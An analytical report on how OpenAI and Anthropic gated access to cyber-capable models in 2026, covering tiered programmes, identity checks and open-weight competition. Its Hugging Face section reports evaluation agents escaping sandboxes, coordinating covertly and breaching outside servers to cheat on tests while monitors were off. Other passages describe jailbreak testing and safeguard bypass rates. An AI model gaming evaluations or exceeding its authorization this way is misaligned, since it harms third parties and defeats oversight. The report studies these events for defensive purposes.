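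OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to a small vetted group. Any TAC member could submit a form to request access, though OpenAI still had to approve the request. Anthropic had no comparable general route, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent two months lobbying it for access.

His objection does not apply to basic TAC, because Anthropic's counterpart to that tier was its Cyber Verification Program, not Glasswing. Anthropic announced the program in a footnote to the Glasswing post. It was for security professionals whose work would be affected by the safeguards on a forthcoming Claude Opus model. Anthropic had less need for such a program before, because Claude Opus 4.6, then its best generally available model, had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests.

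When OpenAI expanded TAC, the two companies' offers compared as follows:

| Who | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| General users | GPT-5.4, with safeguards that could interrupt security work | Claude Opus 4.6, without blocking safeguards for cybersecurity |
| Verified professionals | GPT-5.4 with fewer interruptions | A verification program, announced for a forthcoming Opus model |
| Selected users | GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.4 | Claude Mythos Preview, a new and more capable model |

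Being left out of the selected group restricted a defender more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. A researcher whom OpenAI turned down for GPT-5.4-Cyber could still use GPT-5.4, and could get fewer interruptions through basic TAC. An organization outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview in any form.

### Which model was more capable?

A more dangerous model would justify a narrower release, but no public test appears to have compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber directly. Anthropic had the stronger public evidence in April. It described real software flaws that its model had found, including the three above, which the developers had already patched. OpenAI published no scores for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

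Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt describe Mythos Preview as a leap beyond Opus 4.6. They add that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within weeks, scored close to Mythos on cybersecurity benchmarks. This suggests, but does not prove, that GPT-5.4 had been further behind. If it was, Anthropic had more reason to be cautious in mid-April than OpenAI did.

Differences in capability explain the companies' later decisions less well. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 generally, with safeguards, and restricted only the more permissive versions. On 2 June, Anthropic still said that it lacked safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. The two models may have differed more in their ability to find unknown flaws than their benchmark scores suggest. If not, the companies disagreed about how much protection a similarly capable model needed.

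### Differential access

The idea behind both programmes is older than either. In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, proposed what it called "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* sets out three approaches, which become stricter as models become more capable:

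- Promote Access suits lower-risk capabilities, which developers should spread widely and encourage defenders to adopt.
- Manage Access suits medium-risk capabilities, which developers should distribute under controls while giving priority to certain defenders.
- Deny by Default suits higher-risk capabilities, which developers should give only to select defenders.

OpenAI's free scanning for open-source projects fits Promote Access. TAC fits Manage Access, with GPT-5.4-Cyber under tighter control than the general models.

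Glasswing is harder to classify. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the 2025 proposal, discuss it as a form of managed access, but it could equally be Deny by Default, since Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations and had no plans to release it. Either way, it was stricter than TAC, as IAPS would recommend for a more capable model. Ee and Kraprayoon also compare Glasswing to one of their own ideas, a "rapid response force" in which AI developers work with a few organizations whose software many others depend on. They had suggested Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing partners.

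IAPS also argues that these approaches work best when they serve a specific purpose. Glasswing did this better, because Anthropic chose partners to secure particular software and promised to report what it could about their fixes within 90 days. OpenAI wanted to help legitimate defenders in general, which makes success harder to define.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to play a larger role because, they argue, AI companies lack the classified intelligence needed to judge which defenders matter most to national security. They propose that the government negotiate access for its agencies and for operators of critical infrastructure. This would give elected governments more influence over who gets access, but the choice would still be centralized, which OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

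### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic widened access on 2 June by extending Glasswing to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power, water and healthcare sectors. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By then, its position on who should eventually have access was close to OpenAI's, but the two companies still differed on how soon.

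A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general model of the same class as Mythos. When its classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. OpenAI had rerouted requests in a similar way in February, sometimes without telling users, but Anthropic promised to tell them each time. It said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch for any restricted topic, including cybersecurity and biology.

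A week earlier, Anthropic had said that robust enough safeguards did not yet exist. It now said they existed but would sometimes catch harmless requests. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic had therefore found a way to release the model by blocking more than necessary, which protected the public but did little for defenders outside Glasswing. When their security requests triggered the classifiers, Opus 4.8 answered instead.

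Glasswing's members could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's approach was now much like OpenAI's, in that both companies offered everyone a general model with safeguards and gave approved users fewer restrictions.

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

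In August, Anthropic also made Mythos 5's cyber capabilities available through security partners' products and created a $35 million credit fund for open-source developers, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported.

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its verification program with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them:

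- Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access covers authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Only organizations can apply, for up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews them together with the US government. Glasswing's members moved into this tier without reapplying.

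Every tier included Mythos models, with safeguards that varied by tier. A freelance bug hunter could therefore apply to use a class of model that Anthropic had limited to about 50 organizations in April. The program had also come to resemble OpenAI's in that both companies used Persona for identity checks, generally limited individuals to the lowest tier, and had separate arrangements for members who wanted to serve outside customers.

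Anthropic was more open than OpenAI about what applicants had to prove. A penetration-testing firm could support its application for Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither could show at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Rejected applicants could try again after seven days. Anthropic's requirements are close to the "clear, objective criteria" that OpenAI had promised in April, and show that a company can publish such criteria for a higher tier.

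Anthropic also kept some discretion, warning that meeting the listed requirements did not guarantee approval. In October, it said it was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI, by contrast, included defence organizations and law enforcement among the users it was already serving in September.

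## Can identity checks keep these capabilities from attackers?

Identity checks can keep some attackers out of Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) and make misuse riskier for those who get in. They cannot keep these capabilities from attackers for long, because attackers can download other developers' models that do similar work and require no check. They also do nothing to stop AI agents from breaking into systems without being told to, as OpenAI's own agents did to another company in July 2026.

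### The argument for checking identity

In April, OpenAI argued that the risk from a model's cyber capabilities depends partly on who is using it. In the system card for GPT-5.5, released the same month, OpenAI described its strategy as adding friction for attackers while helping defenders work faster. It did not spell out why knowing a user's identity makes it safe to relax the safeguards, but the argument seems to be this:

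1. If OpenAI knows who a user is, it can hold that user to account for misuse.
2. Attackers do not want to be held to account, so most of them will avoid the check.
3. Few of the people who pass the check are therefore attackers.
4. OpenAI can therefore loosen its safeguards for those people without adding much risk.

The conclusion also requires that the few attackers who pass the identity checks cannot cause much harm. A bank with a thousand cardholders can tolerate two thieves because each can steal only a limited amount, but it is less clear that OpenAI can tolerate two attackers with a model that writes exploits.

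### Holding users to account

An identity check makes a ban harder to evade, because a banned user has to pass the check again under a different name instead of opening another anonymous account.

OpenAI can also temporarily withdraw access to a model without banning anyone. In its developer guide, OpenAI warns API customers that it may cut off their whole organization if they have not given each of their users an identifier, which gives companies a reason to track what each user does.

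Losing access is a mild penalty for someone who already has the exploit they wanted. Any heavier penalty depends on the police, and a hacker who works for a foreign government, or lives under one that tolerates such work, has little to fear from them. OpenAI also has to notice the misuse first. It can see a member's requests, but usually not what the member later does with the answers, so it may never connect an attack to the account used to prepare it.

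### Who would avoid the check?

OpenAI has published cases of attackers using its models through ordinary accounts. In *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), it described banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to a Russian-speaking developer of Windows malware. The developer took some precautions to avoid detection, which fits the idea that attackers prefer to stay anonymous. But those accounts did not require an ID, so the case does not show what the developer would have done if OpenAI had asked for one.

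Most criminals probably have little reason to apply. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. OpenAI also wrote in its February 2026 threat report that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. An attacker who finds one company's checks inconvenient can therefore use another's model for that stage.

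This supports the claim that few attackers will join TAC, but it also means the check sends many of them elsewhere without stopping them. The attackers with the most reason to apply are those who need the strongest model available, such as an intelligence service preparing to break into a well-defended network. They are also best able to present a convincing identity and to tolerate losing it, so the check probably works best against people who would have done the least damage.

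### What an impostor would gain

The harm an impostor could do depends heavily on the tier. In August, OpenAI published a test of how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login system:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
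| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

An impostor would gain almost nothing on these requests from Daybreak Blue, though they would meet fewer blocks on less extreme ones, but would gain a great deal from Daybreak Red. OpenAI requires a separate approval for Red, so neither passing the identity check nor getting into Blue gives access to the models where a mistake would do the most harm. This separate approval is the best feature of the design, and it makes the basic tier much easier to justify than critics of automated checks might suppose.

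Admitting an impostor to the top tier has also become riskier since April. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity, but by November it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. A model can reach the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

An attacker may not need to join if the general models are good enough. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted in May that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Anthropic's restricted model and that anyone could use it. In that case, the identity check keeps from attackers only what the more permissive version can do beyond the general model with its safeguards.

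The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested those safeguards before GPT-5.5's release and found that experts could get past them. OpenAI then made changes, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. AISI had also received GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate, but its list of blog posts up to late October includes no evaluation of that model. The public therefore has no independent measure of how well OpenAI protected the permissive model at the centre of the April announcement.

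### An invented example

OpenAI has not published the figures needed to judge how well its check works, so this example uses invented ones to illustrate what to look for. Suppose that 5,000 people apply and 1% of them are attackers. Suppose also that the check stops 80% of the attackers and wrongly rejects 4% of the honest applicants.

| | Attackers | Honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 50 | 4,950 |
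| Rejected | 40 | 198 |
| Admitted | 10 | 4,752 |

Screening reduces the share of attackers from 1% of applicants to about 0.2% of the people admitted. But it still gives ten attackers looser safeguards and turns away 198 defenders.

Most of the rejected applicants are also honest: 198 of the 238, or about five in six, because far more honest people than attackers apply. If OpenAI's real figures are anything like these, a rejection is weak evidence that somebody is dangerous. This strengthens the case for letting a person review rejections, which OpenAI's support staff said they could not overturn.

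Now suppose that the programme doubles and 10,000 people apply. If nothing else changes, attackers still make up about 0.2% of members, but there are 20 of them. The harm they can do depends on how many are admitted, so a stable percentage is not enough to show that expansion is safe. The number of defenders admitted also doubles, to 9,504, and the expansion is worthwhile if the additional defenders prevent more harm than the ten additional attackers cause.

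A stricter check would also reject more defenders. If OpenAI could stop 90% of attackers by wrongly rejecting 8% of defenders, then of the original 5,000 applicants, five attackers would get in and 396 defenders would be shut out. About 40 more defenders would lose access for each additional attacker kept out. That may be worthwhile for a model rated Critical but not for a tier that mostly helps people review their own code.

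The example uses a fixed proportion of attackers among applicants, but that proportion depends on how many attackers choose to apply. More would apply if the model were more powerful or if they heard that the check was easy to pass.

### Monitoring after approval

In the example, the ten attackers and the 4,752 defenders all pass the identity check. OpenAI can tell them apart only by what they do next, so it keeps monitoring members after approving them.

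Suppose monitoring catches eight of the ten attackers and leads OpenAI to wrongly suspend 1% of the honest members. Two attackers remain, and about 48 defenders lose access they had earned. Monitoring removes most of the attackers who passed the original check and harms defenders much less than that check did, because it uses evidence of behaviour as well as identity.

Identifying attackers quickly matters as much as identifying them accurately, because Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards that would otherwise block suspicious requests. An attacker may get an answer before OpenAI examines the account, and suspending the attacker a week later would only prevent further help. In August, OpenAI said it was working on better monitoring, to be introduced in the following weeks, so it evidently did not consider the existing system sufficient.

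### Stolen accounts, false documents and real professionals

To guard against stolen accounts, OpenAI now requires individual members to use a physical security key. The key protects the login well, and it is probably OpenAI's most convincing reply because it does not depend on judging anyone's character. It does not cover everything that can happen on a member's computer after they sign in, and OpenAI again relies on monitoring for that.

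Attackers can try to pass an identity check with false documents. OpenAI says a document is only part of the evidence, and for higher-risk capabilities it wants stronger verification, "clearer signals of intent, and better visibility into use". That makes sense, since a forger with a convincing passport may still lack a convincing history. But OpenAI has not said how much history it requires, and many honest newcomers to security do not have much either. It has also not published how often false documents succeed.

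An identity check does not stop a real penetration tester from using the model on a system outside the client's contract. OpenAI tries to prevent such misuse with rules on approved use, legal attestations and monitoring. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it said it may act even against dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm.

Monitoring is weakest against testers who go beyond what a client authorized, because their requests may look exactly like authorized work. But these testers are also the easiest to hold accountable, because OpenAI knows their names or their employers', the contract shows what the client allowed, and they could lose their careers. So the first step of OpenAI's argument holds up best for these testers, whom a document check cannot screen out.

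### Has an approved member misused the programme?

No public source appears to document an approved member misusing TAC or Daybreak. The malware developer that OpenAI banned in 2025 used ordinary accounts, months before the programme existed. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report also describes a banned ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, who tried to plan a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister, but that case did not involve an approved member either.

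The lack of publicly known misuse is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI is the most likely to know of misuse, and it does not appear to have published how many members it has suspended or why. Victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. The programme was also small and new for much of the year. It would be much better evidence if OpenAI regularly published the number of suspensions by tier, even without details.

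### Open-weight models

An identity check works only if the company controls access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, explains that monitoring, bans and access controls cannot apply to every copy of such a model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

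How long TAC can keep these capabilities from attackers depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 tasks that each measure a specific skill, such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, the model for which OpenAI had opened TAC in February. GLM-5.2 was released in June, four months after OpenAI began asking frequent users of GPT-5.3-Codex's riskier capabilities for ID, and people could download it without showing ID.

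The gap was wider on longer operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations and none included active defenders. Overall, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A long run cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

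*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a more recent estimate. It found in October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, around the time of OpenAI's April announcement.

Open-weight models seem to lag further in cybersecurity than in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different tests and models.

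*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), from Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Zhipu AI, so it has an interest in the findings. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in its own assessment, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026), from Epoch AI, showed that the model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates. The researchers did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

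Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the view he attributed to the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, that powerful offensive capabilities can no longer be limited to benign users. This is right about any particular capability, because an identity check can only delay attackers' access to it, but the delay can still be useful. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. Half a year is long enough to find and fix many flaws, if the defenders who need the models can get them.

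Open-weight models therefore weaken the case for verification and strengthen the case for broad access. If an attacker can download a model nearly as good, OpenAI does less harm by mistakenly admitting that attacker, and more harm by rejecting a defender who faces attackers using such models. OpenAI used a version of this argument in its April action plan. The argument works well for models that open-weight developers have nearly matched, but less well for GPT-6 Cyber, because attackers could not yet download an equivalent.

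### The Hugging Face incident

The argument for checking identity assumes that the danger comes from the user. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, even though no user had asked them to.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. To find the limit of their abilities, it reduced their refusals and turned off the classifiers that protect its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models ran as agents, which act on their own through software tools, and had to exploit flaws in test programs and retrieve hidden answers. OpenAI had put them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access.

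The agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, and used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed online. Over the next few days, the agents used these together with previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain some private data. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

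The agents were trying to cheat on the test and had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Some of the tasks may have been impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but would serve the goal. Others recognized the activity as unethical and declined to join.

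Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its models to the intrusion the next day. By then, Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said, "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record.

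An identity check would not have prevented the attack, because the people running the test were authorized OpenAI staff and nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company. Holding users accountable makes little sense when they neither wanted the attack nor knew about it.

Monitoring the agents would have helped. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It later estimated that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. People could have acted even earlier, because an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board in late May, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

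### Misuse or misalignment

TAC's customers work under different conditions from that test. OpenAI never offered them the research model, and OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the model and restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI also found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Using an approved model in its standard setting is therefore much safer than the July figures alone suggest.

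But TAC exists to loosen safeguards, and its members use agents for the same sort of work that went wrong. When OpenAI expanded Daybreak on 10 August, it acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means a model pursuing a goal in ways its user did not intend. In April, OpenAI had reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the tendencies or the long-range autonomy to escape the company's control or sabotage its research. After the July incident, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world.

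Other organizations have had the same problem. During a routine cybersecurity test at AISI, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI, a government safety institute, was investigating Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and few users would be more trustworthy. In September, AISI also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

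The precautions against this are technical. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to keep agents in isolated environments away from sensitive systems and the open internet, to specify which systems the agents may access, and to test whether the isolation works. It also offers an automatic reviewer in Codex that examines actions needing elevated permissions and can block destructive ones. When OpenAI ran it on records from the July incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions.

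OpenAI's August list of measures made security keys compulsory for individual members but only "strongly" encouraged Daybreak customers to use the automatic reviewer instead of giving Codex full access to their machines. A key suits almost everyone, while the reviewer might interrupt legitimate testing. Even so, OpenAI's rules were stricter about who could log in than about what an honest member's agent could do afterwards.

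## Did access widen after April, and did it help defenders?

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) to more companies and governments, and began subsidizing defenders that had small budgets. Access narrowed for individuals, though. In April, a freelance researcher could request OpenAI's most permissive model, but by November individuals could not apply for any specialized model. People used OpenAI's tools to fix many flaws in those months, but most of the published results came from OpenAI's own staff or from projects separate from TAC.

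### Daybreak and its partners

OpenAI launched Daybreak, a broader effort than TAC, in the second week of May. Turner explained in *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (2026) that TAC helped vetted users find and fix flaws, while Daybreak was also for developers who wanted to write secure software from the start. According to Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Daybreak included ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with TAC approval, and Codex Security, OpenAI's code-scanning tool.

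In August, OpenAI extended the name Daybreak to TAC's access tiers. This makes OpenAI's later results harder to interpret, because a fix it credits to Daybreak may have come from someone who never went through TAC's checks.

On 22 June, OpenAI started a partner programme that let security vendors and consultancies use GPT-5.5 with TAC access in the products and services they sell. In August, it let partners apply for either of the new tiers, including the one for penetration testing. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner keeps access to the model, and the customer gets only the partner's findings and advice.

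This may have been the most useful change of the year for a hospital with three security staff. The hospital would struggle to qualify for a specialized model, but it could now hire a firm that already had access to one. It would still have to pay the firm and trust it to set the limits of the test.

### What the August test measured

On 10 August, OpenAI split its trusted access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). With Blue, OpenAI removed the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, its best general model at the time. With Red, it offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less and to be better at finding unknown flaws and building exploit chains.

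OpenAI created a test of advanced requests to show the difference. On this test, Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.5-Cyber's rate was 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber's was 95.0%.

The test measured willingness to help. OpenAI did not report how many of the answers worked, how many requests the test contained, or whether any request mentioned the owner's permission.

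Blue removes only the outside monitor, and Sol itself refused almost every request in this test, so removing the monitor changed the result for only about one request in 200.

OpenAI illustrated the tiers with a request for a Mac program that would bypass the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypt Chrome's cookies. Sol, with and without Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, while GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain a method. A penetration tester might need such a program to show a client what an intruder could steal, but criminals use the same technique to take over accounts. A high completion rate is therefore good only if the people asking have permission. OpenAI published no matching figure for how often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses requests it should refuse.

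Most defensive work is less extreme than this. Suppose an analyst finds a suspicious script on an infected computer and asks Sol what it does. Sol may generate an explanation, but the monitor may block it because of the malicious code. Blue removes that block. OpenAI recommends Blue for malware analysis, code review, incident response and checking patches. The test was not designed to cover any of these uses, and OpenAI did not publish a test of how many blocks Blue removes in such work, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

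OpenAI's other August results also suggest that Blue members missed less than the 95% figure implies. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at judging how serious new flaws were, but it did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributed the worse result to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder test, which required building a full exploit for part of Chrome, Sol with Blue did best under the standard limits. Sol therefore did some exploit work in a controlled setting, even though it refused 98% of the requests in the other test.

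### The $1 billion commitment

On 3 September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access, a hundred times the credits it had offered in February. It wanted defenders to use the subsidy within six months, starting in the United States. It gave priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with few security resources.

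OpenAI had promised in April to reach these small defenders, who were missing from its first list of participants. It also offered training and technical help, which partly answers Ee and Kraprayoon's complaint that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a concrete plan for turning access into better defence. It began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides threat intelligence and other help to thousands of American public bodies. An initial group from the public sector and water systems would get Daybreak access and guided training.

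The size of the commitment is hard to assess because OpenAI did not say how large the discount would be or how it would value the access. If it counts usage at its normal prices, the subsidy will cost it less than $1 billion. In early November, OpenAI was still inviting organizations to register interest on its Daybreak page, which gave no figure for how much of the money defenders had used.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the programme, because it sees security as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). A water utility that relies on Daybreak could face a large bill when the subsidy ends. The utility can still reasonably accept the help, but it should find out the later price before depending on it.

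### Governments

Governments gained access faster than any other group. On 14 April, OpenAI was not yet offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies. By the end of the month, it had promised to extend TAC to governments "at every level", from national security bodies to local emergency services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. By 22 June, it had TAC partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions.

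On 23 September, OpenAI said it would offer Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy companies and telecommunications. OpenAI arranged access through the Ministry of Digital Transformation, which was using Daybreak by mid-November.

NATO was a much larger user, at up to 300 billion tokens a month. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, describes how NATO's communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models. The token figure shows heavy use at the peak but does not measure how much safer NATO's networks became, because an AI agent can use many tokens rereading the same code without finding anything. The agency's general manager, Dylan Browne,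 said NATO would learn more about its usage patterns and the economics of the models as it expanded their use, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026).

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's models became more dangerous while it was widening access. In August it delayed GPT-6 Astra, its next general model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

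On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model that it also rated Critical. It outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra did not refuse. OpenAI first gave it to a few Red customers and said it would extend access to all Red customers in the following weeks.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, partly in response to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Eric Wallace, a researcher at OpenAI, said the model's training had included a simulation of that incident, as Johnson reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). OpenAI also tightened its identity and account-security requirements and increased monitoring for rule-breaking by the model. Staying within scope also matters to defenders, because a company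 that hires a tester does not want the tester's agent to enter a supplier's network.

### Where access narrowed

In May, OpenAI said it expected access to broaden as its checks improved. It later made its checks on individuals stricter by requiring a physical security key, but their access to the strongest tools shrank, and by November only businesses could apply for Red.

Blue had also fallen behind OpenAI's newest models. In August, it reduced refusals on the best general model OpenAI had released. By November, it did nothing for refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, and a Blue member who used either had the same safeguards as someone without approval. OpenAI listed these levels of access on its help page:

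| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | All approved organizations |
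| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

A Blue member therefore had to choose between a newer model that might refuse and an older one that refused less. The older one, GPT-6 Sol with reduced refusals, was probably still more helpful than GPT-5.4 had been to a TAC member in April. Access had narrowed only relative to what OpenAI had available and what attackers might soon have.

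OpenAI did not explain the exclusions there, but Astra's Critical rating is the most likely reason for excluding Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was also harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions. OpenAI relies on monitoring after it approves a member, so this would be another reason to limit who gets the model with fewer refusals.

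The restriction may be temporary. OpenAI said it was working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, and in November it was expanding an early test to more organizations and individual researchers. But although OpenAI improved its verification during the year, its models improved faster, so the year's experience does not support the idea that better verification alone leads to wider access.

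Individuals also worried about what OpenAI would do with their work. In late October, OpenAI told Blue members with personal accounts that it would soon use their Daybreak sessions "to improve our models", even if they had chosen not to share data. Some feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data to prevent abuse. That answers the main complaint, but OpenAI may still examine sessions in which bug hunters describe unpatched flaws.

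### Codex Security and Patch the Planet

Who received access is easier to establish than whether it helped defenders. OpenAI's best-known figure is that Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities by April. Codex Security is a separate product that developers could run on their own code without TAC approval, so the figure does not measure the effect of reduced refusals.

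By June, OpenAI's numbers were much larger. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of Codex Security's findings as fixed, and OpenAI counted another 500,000 or more as fixed based on automatic checks. These findings included minor ones, and OpenAI did not say how often the automatic checks were right. The 70,000 figure is better evidence because a person looked at each case, but it does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

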